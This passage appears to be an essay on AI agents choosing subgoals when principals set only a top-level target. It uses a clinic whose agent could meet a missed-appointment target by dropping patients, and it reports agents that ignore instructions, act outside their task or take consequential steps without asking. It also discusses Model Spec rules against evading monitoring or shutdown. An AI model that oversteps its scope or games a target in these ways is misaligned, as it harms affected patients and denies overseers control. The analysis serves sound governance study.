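Splitting the reminder programme into versions by time of day wouldn't alter the spread, provided she doesn't care when the messages go out. An instruction to send them at nine in the morning would settle 4 bits of the agent's choice without reducing the spread. But an instruction that the number of visits must not fall below 800 would rule out one programme in four, which is only 0.42 bits, and cut the spread from $6,100 to $3,000.

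The target may determine little of the outcome by this measure. If the 12 programmes that miss it are worth between $46,000 and $51,000, the best and worst of all 16 programmes both meet it, so the manager has supplied half of the bits without narrowing the range of value.

The spread is the most she could lose by leaving the choice open. Her expected loss depends on how likely the agent is to choose each programme. If it were equally likely to choose any of the four, she would lose an average of $2,575 compared with the best programme. If it chose reminders nine times in ten and otherwise dropped patients, the average loss would be $610. A clinic could estimate those probabilities by running the agent repeatedly on a copy of its records, as Ong and Vikati did with software projects.

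The weak point of this measure is $V$, which the manager may never have worked out. If $V$ is $15 a visit, deposits become the best programme and evening sessions the worst. The calculation also counts only what she values, so if she gives no weight to patients who lose their doctor, the $6,100 doesn't include their loss, however large.

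## Has a principal who fixes only the top-level goal delegated most of the ends?

The clinic manager chose one number, and her agent will choose most of what the clinic does to reach it. The case for saying that she has delegated the clinic's ends has three premises:

1. When an executor adopts a means that needs further steps, that means is an end for those steps.
2. A top-level goal usually leaves many means open.
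3. Whoever settles a means that the goal left open chooses an operative end.

If all three are true, a principal who fixes only the top-level goal has left many operative ends to somebody else. To conclude that she has delegated most of the operative ends, we also need to know that the ones she left open are a majority, and that leaving a choice open is the same as delegating it.

The relational reading is that an adopted means is an end for the steps below it, and nothing in planning or machine learning counts against it. It applies only if the executor adopts the means, so a program whose options happen to end at doorways, without any reward for reaching them, hasn't made doorways its ends.

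Some goals leave more means open than others. "Book me the 9.05 to Leeds on Tuesday" leaves little to decide, whereas "cut missed appointments to 10%" allows reminders, deposits, evening sessions and exclusions. People delegate largely to avoid writing instructions as specific as the first. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) call some discretion unavoidable because users give short, incomplete instructions such as "fix a piece of code".

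The third premise is the weakest, because it suggests that a single party settles each open means. An agent might choose reminders because clinics in its training data often used them, or because a software company gave it only a messaging tool. Claude Code picked GitHub Actions in 94% of responses, presumably in large part because of Anthropic's training, but no person may ever have decided that it should pick them. So we can be more confident that the manager didn't choose the reminders than that her agent did.

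Some gaps are also mistakes, such as the description that fitted eight patients, where the manager never meant to leave her agent a choice.

### Most by what count?

Suppose the 10% target needs three subgoals, each of these needs three more, and each of those needs another three. That makes $1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40$ ends, of which the manager chose one, or 2.5%. If she also chose the first three subgoals, her share would be 4 of the 40, or 10%, even if she cared about nothing further down. If the agent then divided each of the lowest 27 ends into three, her share would fall to 4 of 121, or about 3%, though she would have given nothing up.

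By number, then, almost anyone who gives a broad instruction leaves most of the ends to others. Simon's major did so when he told the machine gunner where to stand and what to aim for. The claim is correct, but we can't use it to tell a reckless delegation from a careful one.

If we weight the ends by how much they matter to the principal, she may choose very few of them and still decide most of what matters to her. In the earlier clinic calculation, adding one instruction, to keep at least 800 visits a month, halved the most she could lose by leaving the choice open. But those weights reflect only her priorities, and a patient who loses his doctor would probably say that the agent made the most important choice.

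### Authority over the means

Another objection is that holding an end purely for someone else's sake gives an agent no authority. A translator chooses every word of the French version of a contract, but nobody thinks she controls the deal. If the agent would drop reminders as soon as they stopped serving the target, perhaps it has chosen its ends only in the way the translator chooses words.

The comparison works when the options are nearly equivalent to the principal, as two good translations are, but less well for reminders and exclusions. The law on people who act for others also recognizes this kind of borrowed authority. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of US law, an agent has authority to do what is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. A human assistant told to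 cut missed appointments could therefore probably sign up for a text-message service without asking the manager again. He would have authority to close patients' files only if he could reasonably believe that she wanted that. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so the rule applies to the clinic's AI only by analogy. Still, it suggests that naming a goal confers authority over some means, but not over every means that would work.

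American constitutional law has settled a larger version of this question. The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, yet Congress routinely names an aim and leaves an agency to write the rules. In *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court considered a law that required the president to adjust tariffs to equalise the costs of production at home and abroad. The Court held that Congress may leave such choices to others if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow.

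This test is easy to pass. The only year in which the Court struck down federal laws for lacking such a principle was 1935. One of those laws let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas but gave him no guidance on when to do so.

The Court applied the test again in June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A 1996 law makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises services for rural areas, poorer households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no rate or maximum, but told the Federal Communications Commission to collect enough to support the programmes. It also described whom the programmes should serve and what sorts of service they could cover. The challengers argued that a power to raise money needs a numerical limit.

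The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, asked whether Congress had made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. She read "sufficient" as setting a maximum as well as a minimum, so the commission may not collect more than the programmes need. She also pointed out that a numerical cap could be too high to restrain anyone, while a description of what the money is for might restrain the agency a good deal. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with two colleagues, thought Congress had given away its power to tax.

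Nobody in the case disputed that the commission makes most of the detailed choices. The justices disagreed about how much guidance Congress has to give before those choices count as carrying out its policy. The manager's instruction has the opposite fault from the one the challengers alleged, because it contains a number and little else. An agent can check whether a plan reaches 10%, but can't tell from the instruction what policy the figure serves or where the agent's authority stops. "Get missed appointments down to 10% so that we see more patients, and don't close anyone's file" would come much closer to meeting Kagan's test, while leaving the agent almost as many choices.

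Even so, a principle might make delegation acceptable while leaving it delegation. Justice John Paul Stevens took this view in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), a case about air-quality standards. He agreed that the law was valid, but thought the Court should admit that an agency making rules is exercising legislative power. On his view, the manager with the better instruction has still delegated ends, but has done so responsibly.

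### The right to overrule

The manager can also reject her agent's plan or switch the agent off, so perhaps the ends it chooses remain hers. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Someone who has the right to decide but knows much less than a subordinate may approve whatever the subordinate proposes.

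In the simplest version of their model, a principal and an agent must choose one of several projects. The projects look alike until somebody investigates, and at least one would be a disaster, so an uninformed person would rather do nothing than choose at random. The principal learns the projects' values with probability $E$, and the agent learns them with probability $e$. Each can raise that probability by working harder. The principal's favourite project is worth $B$ to her, while the agent's favourite is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$ is higher the more closely their interests align.

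If the principal holds formal authority, she picks her favourite when she is informed. When only the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal, since it is better for her than nothing. If she gives him formal authority, he picks his own favourite when he is informed and accepts hers when only she is. Before the cost of investigating, her expected benefit is

$$\text{principal decides: } EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B \qquad \text{agent decides: } e\,\alpha B + (1-e)\,E B$$

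Suppose the manager has a 10% chance of working out which programme is best for the clinic, her agent has a 90% chance, and $\alpha$ is 0.8. If she keeps the right to decide, she imposes her own choice 10% of the time and approves the agent's 81% of the time. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough to act. Her expected benefit is $0.748B$ if she keeps the right to decide and $0.73B$ if she gives it up.

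For given levels of effort, the right to overrule the agent is always worth $Ee(1-\alpha)B$ to the principal. It has value only when she and the agent both know enough to choose and would choose differently. Here it is worth less than 2% of $B$. If she raised her own chance of learning enough to choose to 50%, it would be worth 9% of $B$.

But in the model, her closer attention also reduces a human subordinate's effort, because he gains less from investigating if she often replaces his proposal with her own. This gives a principal a reason to stay out of some decisions. Software presumably doesn't become discouraged in this way, which removes one argument for leaving an AI agent alone, though the manager's limited time is still a reason to do so.

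The model overstates the benefits of blind approval and understates the usefulness of vetoes. It assumes that the agent's proposal, on average, leaves the principal better off than doing nothing. At the clinic, dropping patients would meet the target but leave the manager worse off than before. The model also treats the principal as either fully informed or wholly ignorant, although a veto requires less than full information. The manager could reject a list headed "patients to stop booking" even if she had no idea which programme was best.

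The fund in *Consumers' Research* shows how a right to decide can become a formality. A private company estimates what the fund will need each quarter, and under the commission's rules the resulting figures take effect unless the commission acts within 14 days. The Supreme Court was satisfied that the commission remained in charge and the company only advised it, and reversed an appeals court that had doubted the commission was really exercising control. Which court was right about real authority depends on how closely the commission's staff check the figures before the deadline.

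A right to revoke also comes too late to prevent the harm some ends cause. The manager can stop the reminders tomorrow with little harm done, but a patient who was refused an appointment in March may have gone without treatment by the time the manager reads the report in April.

### Preferences nobody stated

Perhaps the instruction contains more than its words. Any sensible assistant would realise that the manager doesn't want an empty clinic, so her unstated preferences may bind the agent as firmly as the 10% does. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, use a definition that makes this precise. A stated goal $G^H$ is misaligned with the person's full goal $G^*$ if there is a plan $\pi$ for which

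$$T(\pi, I, D) \supseteq G^H \quad \text{but} \quad T(\pi, I, D) \not\supseteq G^*$$

$T(\pi, I, D)$ is the set of facts that are true after the agent carries out plan $\pi$ from situation $I$, using the actions in $D$. If the manager's goal $G^H$ is "10% missed" and $G^*$ adds "at least 800 visits", dropping patients satisfies $G^H$ but not $G^*$. The manager's goal is therefore misaligned.

One bad plan is enough to meet the definition, so most short instructions probably do. Whether a goal meets it also depends on what the agent can do. If the clinic's software didn't let the agent refuse bookings, and no other plan pushed visits below 800, the same stated goal would be perfectly aligned. So the manager can protect an unstated preference by withholding a tool.

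Whether an agent can work out the missing preferences is a separate matter. Sikes and Sreedharan tested language models on five standard kinds of planning problem, after hiding some of the conditions a person wanted. The models received the true situation, the person's mistaken beliefs about it, and the plan the person expected, which is more than the clinic's agent would have. In the first experiment, the prompts asked four models to name the person's full goal but didn't suggest asking questions, and none of the models asked any. With the better prompt, the strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, found 44% to 75% of the hidden conditions, depending on the kind of problem. It named all of them, without adding any wrong ones, in 15% to 56% of cases. When the prompts told models to ask questions first, they did much better on some kinds of problem.

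These were fairly small models, and another language model played the person, so the percentages may not carry over to the best current systems. But they illustrate a limit on the objection, which is that an executor can follow an unstated preference only by guessing what it is, and somebody has to decide how to guess. If the manager has never thought about deposits, there is no preference to guess.

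### Genies, sovereigns and longer tasks

Bostrom, who proposed the instrumental convergence thesis, also distinguishes two kinds of advanced AI by how much they do between instructions. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to his book *Superintelligence*, summarises the distinction. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of aims that may be broad and long-range. Bostrom thinks the difference between them is small, and that each could more or less do the other's job.

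Either kind might offer a preview of what it will do. According to the guide, this might not help much if the genie had misunderstood its principal's values. It would have to summarise an enormous number of consequences, and it could point out the troubling ones only if it already suspected that she might object. An AI that was confidently wrong would leave them out. The clinic's agent could send the manager an honest one-page plan with "remove inactive patients from the books" in the middle of a list, because it had no reason to think she would care about that line in particular.

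The guide treats direction and oversight as broadly interchangeable, because the more a person directs a machine, the less it needs to direct itself. It adds that checking in with an AI once a day might be little burden, while approving every internal decision could make the AI too slow to be useful.

A genie that can handle longer commands will make more choices between commands. METR, which evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, on earlier tasks, and METR estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would pass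 a working month of 160 hours in roughly nine months.

A principal who checks only finished work would once have seen it after each hour of human-equivalent effort. With a 27-hour task, she sees it after more than three working days of such effort. The model may do the work much faster than a person would, which leaves her less time to step in.

A longer task doesn't by itself give an executor more discretion. Adding up ten thousand invoices by hand takes days but leaves nothing to decide, and METR's figure of 27 hours comes from tasks with checkable answers, where success is defined unusually precisely. In ordinary work, though, commands that take longer to carry out tend to set higher-level goals. "Send this message" takes a minute, "remind Thursday's patients" an afternoon, and "cut missed appointments to 10%" several months. So longer horizons seem to narrow the gap between genie and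 sovereign, because they let principals give higher-level commands that leave more for the executor to decide.

The two still differ in whether the work ever stops. The manager's agent could reach 10% in May and wait for another command. If she had told it to keep the rate below 10%, it would never finish, and it would be a sovereign on a very small scale. According to the guide, an AI with an ordinary office job would be one too. Many goals that organisations care about also require something to be maintained indefinitely.

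OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted, and OpenAI saw failures that its tests before deployment had missed. The company paused access, then added new tests, began monitoring tasks from start to finish, and gave users more visibility and control.

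### OpenAI's written rules

Most people who give an AI agent a goal never write down what it may do to get there, so the developer's rules fill much of the gap. OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave as the Model Spec, and the 27 October 2025 version deals directly with subgoals (OpenAI, 2025).

It tells a model to act within an agreed "scope of autonomy", which sets out which subgoals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause and ask. The model must stay within the scope even if going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope must include a time limit, after which the model stops until somebody confirms a new one. Any sub-agents must work under the same scope, which addresses the problem of the messaging agent that is never told about limits set higher up.

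If OpenAI's models followed this rule perfectly, the manager would approve the subgoals, or at least the kinds of subgoal, as well as fixing the top-level goal. But the model would probably write them, as it does in OpenAI's own example. A user asks for a business trip to London on certain dates, with a hotel near Canary Wharf and flights from San Francisco. The model replies with a list for approval that includes non-stop flights, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline for making the reservations, none of which the user had mentioned. When the executor drafts the scope and the principal approves it, her real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, depends on how carefully she reads it. OpenAI warns that too many requests for confirmation could train users to accept everything.

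OpenAI also suggests recording scopes in a form that software can check, with entries for permitted tools, limits on those tools, the end time, the maximum cost and additional details. For the clinic, these might read "messaging and booking systems, until 30 June, up to $2,000 a month". Dropping patients would fit within that scope, since it uses the booking system and costs nothing. To rule it out, the scope would need a limit on the tool, such as "may not refuse a booking", or a sentence among the additional details.

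Another rule in the same version lets a model pursue only goals "entailed by applicable instructions". In logic, one statement entails another if the first can't be true without the second. A goal would then entail a subgoal only if every plan for reaching the goal included that subgoal, which would make it a landmark. Neither reminders nor exclusions are landmarks for the manager's 10%, so an agent that read "entailed" strictly could pursue neither and couldn't start.

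OpenAI can't mean this, because the same document expects models to fill in missing details. On a looser reading, an instruction to reach a goal entails using some adequate means. That lets the agent begin, but it permits dropping patients as readily as sending reminders. A third reading adds everything else that applies to the task, including the agreed scope, the user's implied wishes and the Spec's rules about avoiding irreversible side effects. Together these may well rule out dropping patients. They are unlikely to settle whether to send reminders or open in the evening, so even on this reading most of the subgoals the agent chooses are compatible with the instructions but don't follow from them.

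The rule makes better sense as a ban on independent ends. A model may consider aims such as earning revenue for OpenAI, avoiding shutdown, accumulating resources and enforcing morality only when they are "strictly instrumental" to following its instructions. So an agent may obtain a password because it needs one to send reminders, but may not collect passwords for their own sake. The rule relies on the difference between terminal and instrumental goals, and an auditor would need something like the experiments with useless keys to tell whether a model was following it. The rule doesn't help the clinic's agent choose between two means that are both strictly instrumental.

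OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) confirms that models working as agents should fill in details on their own while controlling side effects. It also says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that its models shouldn't pursue it autonomously, so OpenAI deliberately doesn't delegate its own highest end to them. One reason it gives for having written rules is that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" about ethics and values. That reason would also count against Simon's division if the division treated lower-level choices as purely factual.

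OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI puts more weight on judgement, asking models to handle situations their instructions don't address while staying faithful to what people intend.

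*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. Several of the changes concern delegation. Models may not evade a prohibition by acting indirectly or passing the job to another agent. They should raise considerations that a user may have overlooked, but a model that privately decides what somebody "really" wants is substituting its judgement for theirs. OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects from the level that nobody can override to one that users can override explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets this move, though he reports that an AI model thought it made no practical difference.

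A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec strengthens the veto. As KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes it, models should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. This protects the manager's formal authority. If models do make their errors visible, she would also get some of the information that real authority requires. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

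In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to consider a person's immediate request, the deeper aim behind it, and the unstated standards the person would expect Claude to meet. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but it needn't fix them. During long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working without waiting for an answer, such as making its choices clear and reversible, and take special care before doing anything destructive. It should also avoid high-stakes actions that its principals have forbidden or would forbid if asked.

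OpenAI's 2025 wording starts from what the instructions authorise, while Anthropic's rule about high-stakes actions starts from what the principal would refuse. The second is easier to apply to the clinic, because the agent only has to ask whether the manager would forbid closing patients' files and needn't show that the 10% goal entails reminders. But it works only if the agent predicts her answer correctly and recognises that the stakes are high for patients she may not have had in mind.

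### When users object

Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to find descriptions of "agentic delegation failures", cases in which an agent carries out a task in a way that departs from its user's expectations. They found 6,623 such cases in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories. The table shows the categories that bear most directly on who chooses the ends.

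| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from an agreed or expected course | 11.5% |
| Acted outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Made a plan the user hadn't expected | 1.8% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |
| Created needless sub-agents or gave them too much power | 0.6% |

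The largest single category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without getting anywhere.

In communities that mostly discuss coding, 24.5% of users' complaints were about agents that disregarded an instruction or an expected course, and only 1.8% were about agents that made an unexpected plan. That might mean that users are mostly content with the ends agents choose for them, and object when agents override ends the users chose themselves. But Mittal and colleagues warn against treating these shares as rates.

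Their second study shows why. They gave 73 experienced users written scenarios and asked which failures they had experienced. The answers barely correlated with how often each failure appeared on Reddit. When the same users had to recall a failure without prompting, only 36 described a specific one.

The users also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, the failures they rated more serious tended to be the ones they expected to be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and noticeability was −0.61). They rated both consequential steps taken without asking and excessive delegation to sub-agents as serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, and they rated how noticeable they expected failures to be, so the ratings don't show how many failures escaped attention. They do suggest that a manager who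 relies on her veto would be less likely to use it on the more serious failures, because she would be less likely to notice them.

By contrast, users rated being asked too often as one of the least serious failures, at 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.24 for bypassing security controls. An agent that checked with the manager before closing anyone's file would probably annoy her less than developers fear, as long as it didn't also ask about trivial choices such as the font.

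Mittal and colleagues cite research by Pochampally and others on "delegation regret", which found that people often regret it when an agent oversteps its authority, even if they rate the result as a success. This is evidence that users keep some ends for themselves without saying so. Many try to state those ends afterwards. In the scenario study, the most common long-term remedy, at 36% of proposals, was to change the instructions, and one participant began spelling out the boundaries of every task.

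By definition, these failures depart from something the user expected. If the manager has no view on whether reminders go out two or three days ahead, her agent's choice can't disappoint her, and the study would have nothing to record. The study therefore can't show how many ends agents choose without anybody minding or finding out.
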